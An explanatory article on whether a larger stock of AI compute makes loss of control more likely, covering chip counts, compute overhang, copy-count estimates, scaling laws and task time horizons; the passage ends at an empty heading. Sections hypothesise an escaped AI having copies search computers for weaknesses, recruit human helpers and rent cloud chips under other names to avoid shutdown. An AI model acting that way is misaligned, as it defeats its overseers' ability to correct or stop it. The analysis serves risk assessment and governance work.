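# Does More Available Compute Make Loss of Control of Advanced AI More Likely?

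## What do available compute, a capability jump and loss of control mean?

Compute is the computing capacity available to artificial intelligence, provided by chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Some researchers think that a larger stock of compute makes loss of control more likely. They reason that when a much more capable AI system appears, the number of chips already installed affects how many copies of it can run and how soon it can help build a better system. More chips would mean faster change and less time for people to catch a mistake. Others think that putting new chips to work as they arrive keeps progress gradual and easier to manage.

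### Compute and what developers use it for

AI systems run on specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. This work is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the best-known AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research group that uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips exist and who uses them.

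Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers pay for such runs partly because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a measure of model performance to compute, model size or data.

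Running the finished model takes further computing operations, called inference compute. The company uses inference compute each time the model answers a customer, and for every hour that an AI agent (a model carrying out a long task by itself) works inside the company.

Research is the remaining use, and it overlaps with the other two. R&D compute covers everything a developer spends on making better models, including training runs, experiments, and AI agents that do research. The final training runs are the smaller part. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a higher share the year before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that research and training took most of Anthropic's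 compute spending in 2025. Agents are a fast-growing part of these R&D budgets. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

A developer can change these proportions by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments, though it loses revenue by doing so. Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no operational control over some of the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon use to offer its models to their own customers, and so cannot move those chips to research. A developer that wants to expand its research quickly therefore has somewhat less compute available than the total its models run on.

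### How much compute exists, and who has it

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares specifications on paper and can mislead, since running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. By a measure that includes these factors, the world's capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

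By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times the total of a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI finds that the capacity manufacturers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than in 2023, when it grew sixfold. It also estimates that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of electricity, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

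Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these firms and a few others. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

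At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under 40% of the working stock if that was 16 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, 0.6 million. These figures are based on Epoch AI's median estimates, which are very uncertain (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million). Much of the rest is probably used by smaller AI companies, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that determine what people see on Instagram.

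That reserve may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the working stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would be using about 80% of that stock within five years.

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and have signalled similar growth for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep rising at this rate unless AI speeds up the whole economy. Even if spending stopped rising, the stock of compute would keep growing for years, because new chips would keep arriving and each generation does more work per dollar. If a breakthrough came in 2029 instead of 2026, more compute would almost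 certainly be available.

### Capability jumps

A capability jump is an increase in what the best AI systems can do that is large for the time it takes. A much bigger training run could cause one, and so could software progress, meaning better algorithms and data that give more capability for the same compute. Researchers measure both on one scale, called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method matches an old one's results with a tenth of the operations, a run of the old size that uses the new method has ten times the effective compute.

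A large gain is a jump only if it happens quickly. *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, cites an example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Computers solved a standard production planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for 43,000. The gain from algorithms averaged about a doubling each year, which gives people time to adjust, whereas the same gain in a month would clearly be a jump.

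A takeoff is the period, longer than a single capability jump, in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. It might include several jumps, or it might be quick and fairly smooth.

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

The standard reference on loss of control is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition describes loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control". This could happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. A summary by ASIS International, an association of security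 professionals, calls the risk "hypothesized" and adds that regaining control might be expensive or even impossible.

Misuse differs from loss of control because a person remains in charge. ASIS International lists AI-generated ransomware among the goods sold in underground markets. A criminal who buys it has a tool that does what he wants. The harm comes from his purposes, and arresting him is a remedy.

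Loss of control is harder to distinguish from ordinary malfunction. The Safety Report lists both under "risks from malfunctions", alongside fabricated information, faulty code and bad medical advice. They differ in whether people can recover. A developer can, for example, withdraw a model that gives bad medical advice. The difference is smaller for agents, which act with more autonomy and leave people less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. Some cases are also mixed. Someone might release an agent to commit fraud and then find that nobody, including its owner, can stop it. The official definitions in the Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also differ on which borderline outcomes they cover.

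### Three meanings of compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing compute that is not yet used for the most capable AI it could train or run, but people use the term in several ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what it meant, and advises everyone to define the term or drop it. Three of the meanings matter for loss of control, and they involve different dangers.

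In its oldest sense, an overhang is a stock of chips that could run many copies of a new system. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world where plenty of suitable hardware exists before anyone has written the software for powerful AI. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably many. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. The number of copies equals the operations per second that the available chips deliver divided by the operations per second that one copy needs. It therefore rises tenfold with ten times as many chips, or with software that needs a tenth as many operations per copy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, and there would be fewer copies of the best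 model.

The term can also mean chips that could immediately train a much larger system. *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes this as the standard definition, so that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. If chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have performed all the operations of Grok 4's training in roughly 11 hours, and OpenAI's share alone could have done so in about four days. Nobody could use all the world's chips this way, because they have many owners, sit in separate buildings and are already in use for other work. A commenter on the post argues that forecasts should focus on how much hardware one laboratory could use, and that the global supply matters less. Even so, a developer that used its whole fleet for months to train one model could go far beyond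 the largest known run.

Finally, the overhang may be chips left unused because of a rule or a pause. Suppose governments agree on a compute cap, which limits the compute allowed in a training run, a cluster or a developer's research, while factories keep making chips. The capacity kept out of AI development then builds up, and developers can use all of it at once when the cap ends or someone breaks it.

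No reserve of idle chips exists at present. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% so far that year. Any overhang today consists of chips already in use. To use them for a new system, its developer would have to take them off its own products or outbid other customers, which is slower and more expensive than switching on idle ones.

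### From more chips to less control

The argument that links compute to loss of control has four steps:

1. If the stock of chips is larger when a capability jump comes, more compute is available to run the new system and to build on it.
2. With more compute, AI capability grows faster after the jump.
3. Faster growth leaves people less time to test the systems, understand them and correct them.
4. With less time for oversight, loss of control is more likely.

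The comparison is between two worlds that reach the same capability jump with different numbers of chips. Each step in the argument that more chips make loss of control more likely could fail even if the others hold. The extra chips might belong to companies that have no access to the new system. They might add little speed if good ideas are scarcer than computing power. Oversight might speed up too if AI does part of the checking. And the amount of time people have might matter less than how they use it, or than whether the system resists correction.

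The rival claim is that this comparison is flawed because compute affects when jumps happen and how large they are, so the two worlds would probably not reach the same jump. If developers use each new batch of chips as it arrives, models improve in modest steps, society adapts along the way, and a sudden advance has little unused compute to draw on. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* makes a version of this argument, that the overhang would be smaller if AI with human-level general ability arrived earlier, and wonders whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the same idea in mind. On this view, a pause is risky because it lets unused compute build up.

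The rival claim is most plausible for chips that a rule keeps idle and for training runs far smaller than developers could afford. It applies less well to the danger of many copies, because even when a data centre is fully occupied with serving last year's model, its owner can switch it to the new one.

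## Why would spare compute make a breakthrough more dangerous?

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford argued at a 2010 conference in Munich that the danger depends on what held AI back before the breakthrough. If researchers had been waiting for better computers, they would have little computing power to spare when the breakthrough came, and change would be fairly gradual. If they had the computers but lacked the right ideas, much more hardware would be ready to run the new system immediately.

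### Why a late breakthrough would be more sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that computers with more processing power than the human brain would be cheap within several decades. The forecasters expected software that let these computers think as well as a person within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

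The second step is the weak one, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. In *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of the talk, Sandberg (2010) reported that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often brought larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not risen nearly as much. Perhaps progress depended on rare ideas and on experiments that had to be done one after another. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

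Suppose first that hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers then build human-level AI as soon as any computer can run it, which means on roughly the largest machine they can afford. More hardware would let the system get more done, since it could run faster, use more computation on each problem or work as several copies. But its makers have hardly any hardware to add and have to wait for new chips, so the takeoff goes only about as fast as the supply of computing power grows.

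If software is the bottleneck, chips keep getting better and cheaper for years after they are good enough for human-level AI. By the time somebody finds the missing ideas, the largest machines can run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones, so a takeoff can begin without waiting for chips. Sandberg therefore expected a fairly smooth takeoff if human-level AI came early and a sharp one if it came late. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

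Sandberg considered a sharp takeoff dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and researchers would have little time to make the systems safe. Whoever was first would also gain a large advantage, which would tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Precautions would be hard to arrange because a breakthrough after decades of disappointing results would surprise almost everyone. He mentioned slowing the improvement of chips but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested working on the software bottleneck early, while hardware was still scarce. In 2023, OpenAI gave a similar reason for building advanced AI soon.

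### Bostrom's version

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang" in which AIs copy themselves, or people copy them, across cheap hardware until they outnumber humans. The AIs might also think thousands or millions of times faster than people and coordinate better. The paper lists the overhang and AI self-improvement as separate reasons why control could suddenly pass from people to machines.

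Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connects the two with a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for an online reading group, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. It can also raise optimisation power if the extra copies of the system work on AI research.

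A later guide in the series, *Superintelligence 27*, covers Bostrom's view that, on balance, the world should not welcome faster progress in hardware. With more hardware, developers can build a powerful system by brute force, without understanding it well. They are also likely to have a larger overhang when they succeed, which leaves less time to respond and makes it harder to limit how much hardware the AI can reach. Cheap hardware also gives small projects a better chance, and Bostrom thought these were less likely to be careful. He saw one possible benefit in a faster takeoff, which makes it more likely that a single power ends up in charge and can prevent conflict between rivals.

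Some members of the reading group were unconvinced. One asked why a project would reach human-level AI with so much cheap, useful hardware still unbought. If more hardware helps, developers should already have used it to improve earlier, weaker systems. Another member suggested that a system might suddenly become able to use resources that its predecessors could not, but conceded that this sudden change would need its own explanation. A third pointed out that an overhang can multiply the number of copies only once, and that growth after that depends on new chips or better software.

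### Why today's developers can still have an overhang

Today's AI fits the hardware-limited case better, because developers spend nearly all the money they can raise and keep no reserve of idle chips. A discovery that made existing chips much more productive could still move developers some way towards the software-limited case, but their chips would already be fully in use when it was made.

Such developers could have enough computing power for many extra copies, because training a modern AI system takes far more hardware than running it. Sandberg's reasoning implies that they should have little left, but it works only if training and running take about the same amount. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. At 30 chips per instance, a cluster of 30,000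 chips could hold 1,000 instances, and each can work on many tasks at once.

An overhang therefore appears when training ends. Even if the developer spent everything it could raise on the cluster, that cluster is now free to run the finished model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes this reuse in his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources used for training to be enough to run "millions of instances" of the model, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one.

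### How many copies could a training cluster run?

A short calculation gives the rough size of this overhang. Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about three-quarters of a word. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every token. With N parameters, it needs about 2N operations to produce one token, because it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training needs about 6N operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

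If the same cluster then runs the model for as long as training took, it can produce 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens. The size of the model cancels out. To turn tokens into copies, divide by the length of training in seconds (T) and by the number of tokens each copy writes per second (s):

copies = 3D / (T × s)

Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026). Suppose a developer trains a model on the same amount of text in 90 days. Its cluster could then write 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 116,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. People speak at three or four tokens a second, so each copy would write more than ten times as fast as a person talks, day and night.

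The formula also shows how a developer's commercial choices affect the number of copies. Meta trained that Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20. Companies use far more because a small model with long training is cheaper to run, and the savings grow with every customer. With the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, Meta could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been more capable, but the cluster could have run only about a tenth as many copies.

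A developer that uses a larger cluster to train a larger model can't run proportionately more copies of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that the standard recipe splits extra training compute equally between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute then means about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. After a training run of the same length, the larger cluster can hold about 3.2 times as many copies of its model as the smaller cluster can of its own. Copies of a finished model rise in proportion to the chips available to run it. Each chip a developer can add after training therefore matters more for the danger of sudden copying than each chip it used to train a bigger model.

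#### Corrections to the estimate

The figure of 116,000 assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't. Large training runs use 40% to 70% of the chips' peak capacity, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). When a model generates text, the chips repeatedly fetch its parameters from memory and spend much of their time waiting for them. If the chips reach 40% of capacity in training but only 10% when generating text, the cluster can run about 29,000 copies.

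Long contexts reduce the number of copies further. An agent that has worked for hours may need to refer to hundreds of pages of its own notes and results. The rule of 2N operations per token leaves out the operations this takes, and the stored text takes up memory that other copies could use. If long contexts double the computing resources needed per token, about 14,000 copies can run.

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. This hardly changes the result, because the saving applies to both training and running the model and so cancels out, as N did. But the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory, which can make them less efficient. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes, raises the number because it adds to the compute needed for training without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model.

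The copies can do fewer tasks at once if each task takes long reasoning. A model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Forethought calculates that if a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much inference compute per task, the system can take on only 1% as many tasks at once. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the policy research institute GovAI, also predicts fewer simultaneous copies if performance comes from longer reasoning.

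Forethought adds that the first human-level systems might then cost more to run than people doing the same work. Researchers could study them and show them to political leaders while they were still rare. If the systems instead cost much less than human workers, their owner could spend the profits on renting chips to run more copies, and so earn still more. An expensive first system might not stay expensive for long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

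With these corrections, a reasonable guess is that a single cluster of this kind could run tens of thousands of copies, or fewer if each task needs very long reasoning. That is far fewer than Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined, which was a population larger than humanity. It is still many more workers than any AI company employs, and they could start within days after training ends.

### What thousands of copies could do

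Epoch AI has an optimistic model of how much work copies of an AI system could do. It assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and that more training compute makes each copy more productive. Output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute (not time, as it was above) and c is a constant of roughly 1. Doubling the chips used for each would raise output about fourfold. Epoch AI describes the model as a simplification and expects it to hold only within limits.

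Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles research output. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a "stepping on toes" effect, meaning diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel. Researchers duplicate one another's work, wait for the same results and spend time coordinating. If research speed rose with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, 100 times as many researchers would make research only ten times as fast.

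One problem for Shulman and Sandberg's argument is that they explained slow progress in software partly by saying that more researchers could not replace time. If 10,000 people can't do ten years' work in one year, 14,000 copies that appear all at once may not do it either, and a late breakthrough might be less sudden than they expected. The best reply is that hardware can also make the copies faster. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which would shorten chains of reasoning that adding slower workers could not. But faster thinking doesn't make a physical experiment or a long training run finish sooner.

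Copies are most useful when a job divides into independent pieces. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude model had found an unknown enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that Anthropic's researchers had set about 950 agents to search a large DNA database. The search lasted 21 hours, so the agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly what a person with a full-time job works in ten years.

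The agents could divide up the database because searching one part of it doesn't depend on the results from another. Finding out what the enzymes do is a different kind of job, and according to Bassi the company's experts did not yet know. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported objections from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, and that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He did not allege deliberate copying. The case is good evidence that a developer can put nearly a thousand agents to work on one problem, but weaker evidence of how much they can discover by themselves.

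Several harmful activities are also easy to divide among many copies of an AI system. A system that wanted to escape its developer's control could have different copies look for weaknesses in different computers or approach different people for help. Diminishing returns would slow these efforts less than they slow research, because one success might be enough.

Many copies also produce more activity than people can review. At 50 tokens a second, 116,000 copies would write about 500 billion tokens a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, so reading everything would take about three million people. Reading the output of just 14,000 copies would still take nearly 400,000 people. A developer would have to check samples or have other AI systems do most of the reading.

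Rare faults would occur often at this scale. If 100,000 copies each did 100 tasks a day, a fault that appeared once in a million tasks would appear ten times a day. Because the copies share the same parameters, a flaw in one is probably present in all of them, unlike at a large company, where employees have different characters and may report one another's misconduct. A developer can remove such a flaw from every copy at once, but only after noticing it.

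### Renting chips after control has failed

The copies discussed so far run on chips that their developer controls. If a system had already escaped that control, the rest of the world's chips would matter too. Cloud companies rent AI chips to many customers, and a system with money, or with human helpers willing to spend theirs, could in principle become one of them.

A large rental market would make such a system harder to stop. Even if its developer switched off its own data centre, copies could still be running elsewhere, under other names and perhaps in other countries, and investigators would have to find each one. Small orders are also harder to notice in a big market with many sellers. *Superintelligence 27* raised an earlier form of this concern, that abundant hardware makes it harder to limit what an AI can reach.

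To rent compute, the system would still need a copy of its own parameters, a way to pay, and sellers who did little to vet their customers. Running one instance of a leading model takes a few dozen expensive chips, so running many copies would cost a lot and might attract attention. Rental therefore makes it harder to regain control after it has been lost, but has much less effect on whether it is lost.

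### Chips that are already serving customers

The most practical objection is that chips already in use are not spare. A company that answers millions of customers' questions a day needs chips to do so, and the customers' payments help it buy more. Even its training cluster may be needed for other work when a run ends, such as experiments for the next model. Counting all the chips in the world, or in one company, would therefore greatly overstate how many are available for a new system.

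Owners can reassign chips from other work to a new system, and AI Impacts counts any hardware that people can divert in this way as part of the overhang. The fleet that serves customers is also large. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that the inference compute a model uses over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of its training compute, because a developer that used very little inference compute could save money by training a smaller model and using more compute for each answer. Forethought says that deploying leading commercial systems usually takes more compute than training them.

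A successful developer therefore has a large fleet of chips running its old model, in addition to the cluster that trained the new one. A training run as large as Grok 4's, spread over 90 days, would have occupied less than a tenth of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had moved its whole fleet to the resulting model, it could have run more than ten times as many copies as the training cluster alone could. By the calculation above, that is from 140,000 to more than a million copies, and the top of that range is close to Amodei's "millions".

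A developer can run a new model on its existing chips in two ways, with different risks. It can give customers the new model in place of the old one, which costs it little and is what companies normally do. Most of the copies then work on separate tasks for different people. Or it can take chips away from customers and use them for its own projects, including AI research, which could speed up the next advance. The copies on these projects may work together for weeks with access to the company's code and unreleased models, so a fault in them could do more damage.

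A company can gain only so much compute for research by taking chips away from customers. OpenAI already used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, so it could at most have roughly doubled that share, and only by no longer serving any customers. A company might do this for a few months if it believed the new system's research was worth more than the lost sales, or that a rival was about to do the same.

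## How much more capable does extra compute make a model?

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to research can also use them to train a larger model. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much better that model will be at predicting text, but they are much less sure how the improvement will affect which tasks it can do.

### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token. It gives a probability to every possible token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

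Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor:

loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Cutting it by another 11% takes another factor of ten, or 100 times the original compute. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the original compute.

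Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' advice to the use of results from early in training, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

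Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a formula that separates the sources of error:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because the preceding words don't fully determine which word a writer will choose next. The N term shrinks as the model grows, and the D term shrinks as the model trains on more text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and produced inaccurate constants. They reconstructed the data from a published graph and got:

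loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. Ten times the compute multiplies N and D by about 3.16 each, which lowers the loss to 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921. This removes a third of the removable error but reduces the total loss by less than 3%. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

These formulas describe past training runs, and nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Their predictions also become less accurate the further they extrapolate beyond the runs they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports this pattern for the Chinchilla formula, which researchers fitted to small runs and used to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times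 as much compute.

### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A model could become much better at arithmetic, for example, while its loss hardly changed.

Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 80% per step it finishes a ten-step task 11% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to calculate the longest task that a model can finish half the time:

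number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete about 690, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

Real models don't make mistakes at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge. All the models became more likely to make a mistake when their input included their own earlier mistakes, and increasing model size did not reduce this effect.

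### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

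Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Counting only perfect answers gives no credit for getting three digits out of four right. When they instead counted how many tokens were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. Berti and colleagues reply that this is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Strict marking often suits dangerous abilities better too, because an attempt to break into a computer, for example, either works or fails.

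The evidence since then is mixed. The survey describes a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. Recall of the biographies rose abruptly above a certain model size, even when the researchers measured loss, which gives partial credit. Sun and Wang, also in 2025, compared several thousand published models on twelve tests and found no sharp jumps, but averaging over many different models could have hidden jumps in individual ones.

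In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed how both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions. At some sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, those that had learned to add long numbers and those that had not. The share that had learned rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump, at a size determined partly by chance.

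The researchers found a similar split in language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters, partly reset it in 80 different ways, and trained each version further. On a multiple-choice exam, some versions learned to answer in the right format and others never did. Versions of a model three times as large reliably learned the format. The two groups were still visible when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

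Nobody can afford to train hundreds of the largest models to see whether they behave the same way as smaller ones. If they do, a training run ten times larger will improve average ability by a roughly predictable amount, but the developer won't know in advance which particular skills the model will have. A developer that goes straight to the large run also misses any warning signs that might have appeared in models of intermediate size.

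### How compute affects the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on a set of mainly software tasks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how much of this growth came from compute. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, or training compute multiplied by software quality, A. Software improves as researchers run experiments:

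rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 - β) × E^λ

E is the compute available for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of R&D compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

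They tested part of this theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same software but different amounts of compute. Under the theory, ten times the compute should multiply the time horizon by a constant factor, and this was roughly true over about four orders of magnitude. After they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and training text, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the groups they compared. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, that requires about 65% fewer mistakes per step, a much bigger change than the fall in loss would suggest.

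Two model families are weak evidence for a general law. Whitfill and colleagues estimated Qwen's time horizons from other tests and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also levelled off somewhat among the largest models, so 2.8 may be too high for current ones.

Compute explained only part of the growth in time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to software progress, which they estimate had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 3.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 37, so software may have contributed less than the growth in training compute or far more.

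They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In this forecast, AI succeeds at month-long tasks half the time by 2033, instead of by 2029 if the old trend continues. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks is delayed by seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off suggests, even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

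#### The figures for late 2026

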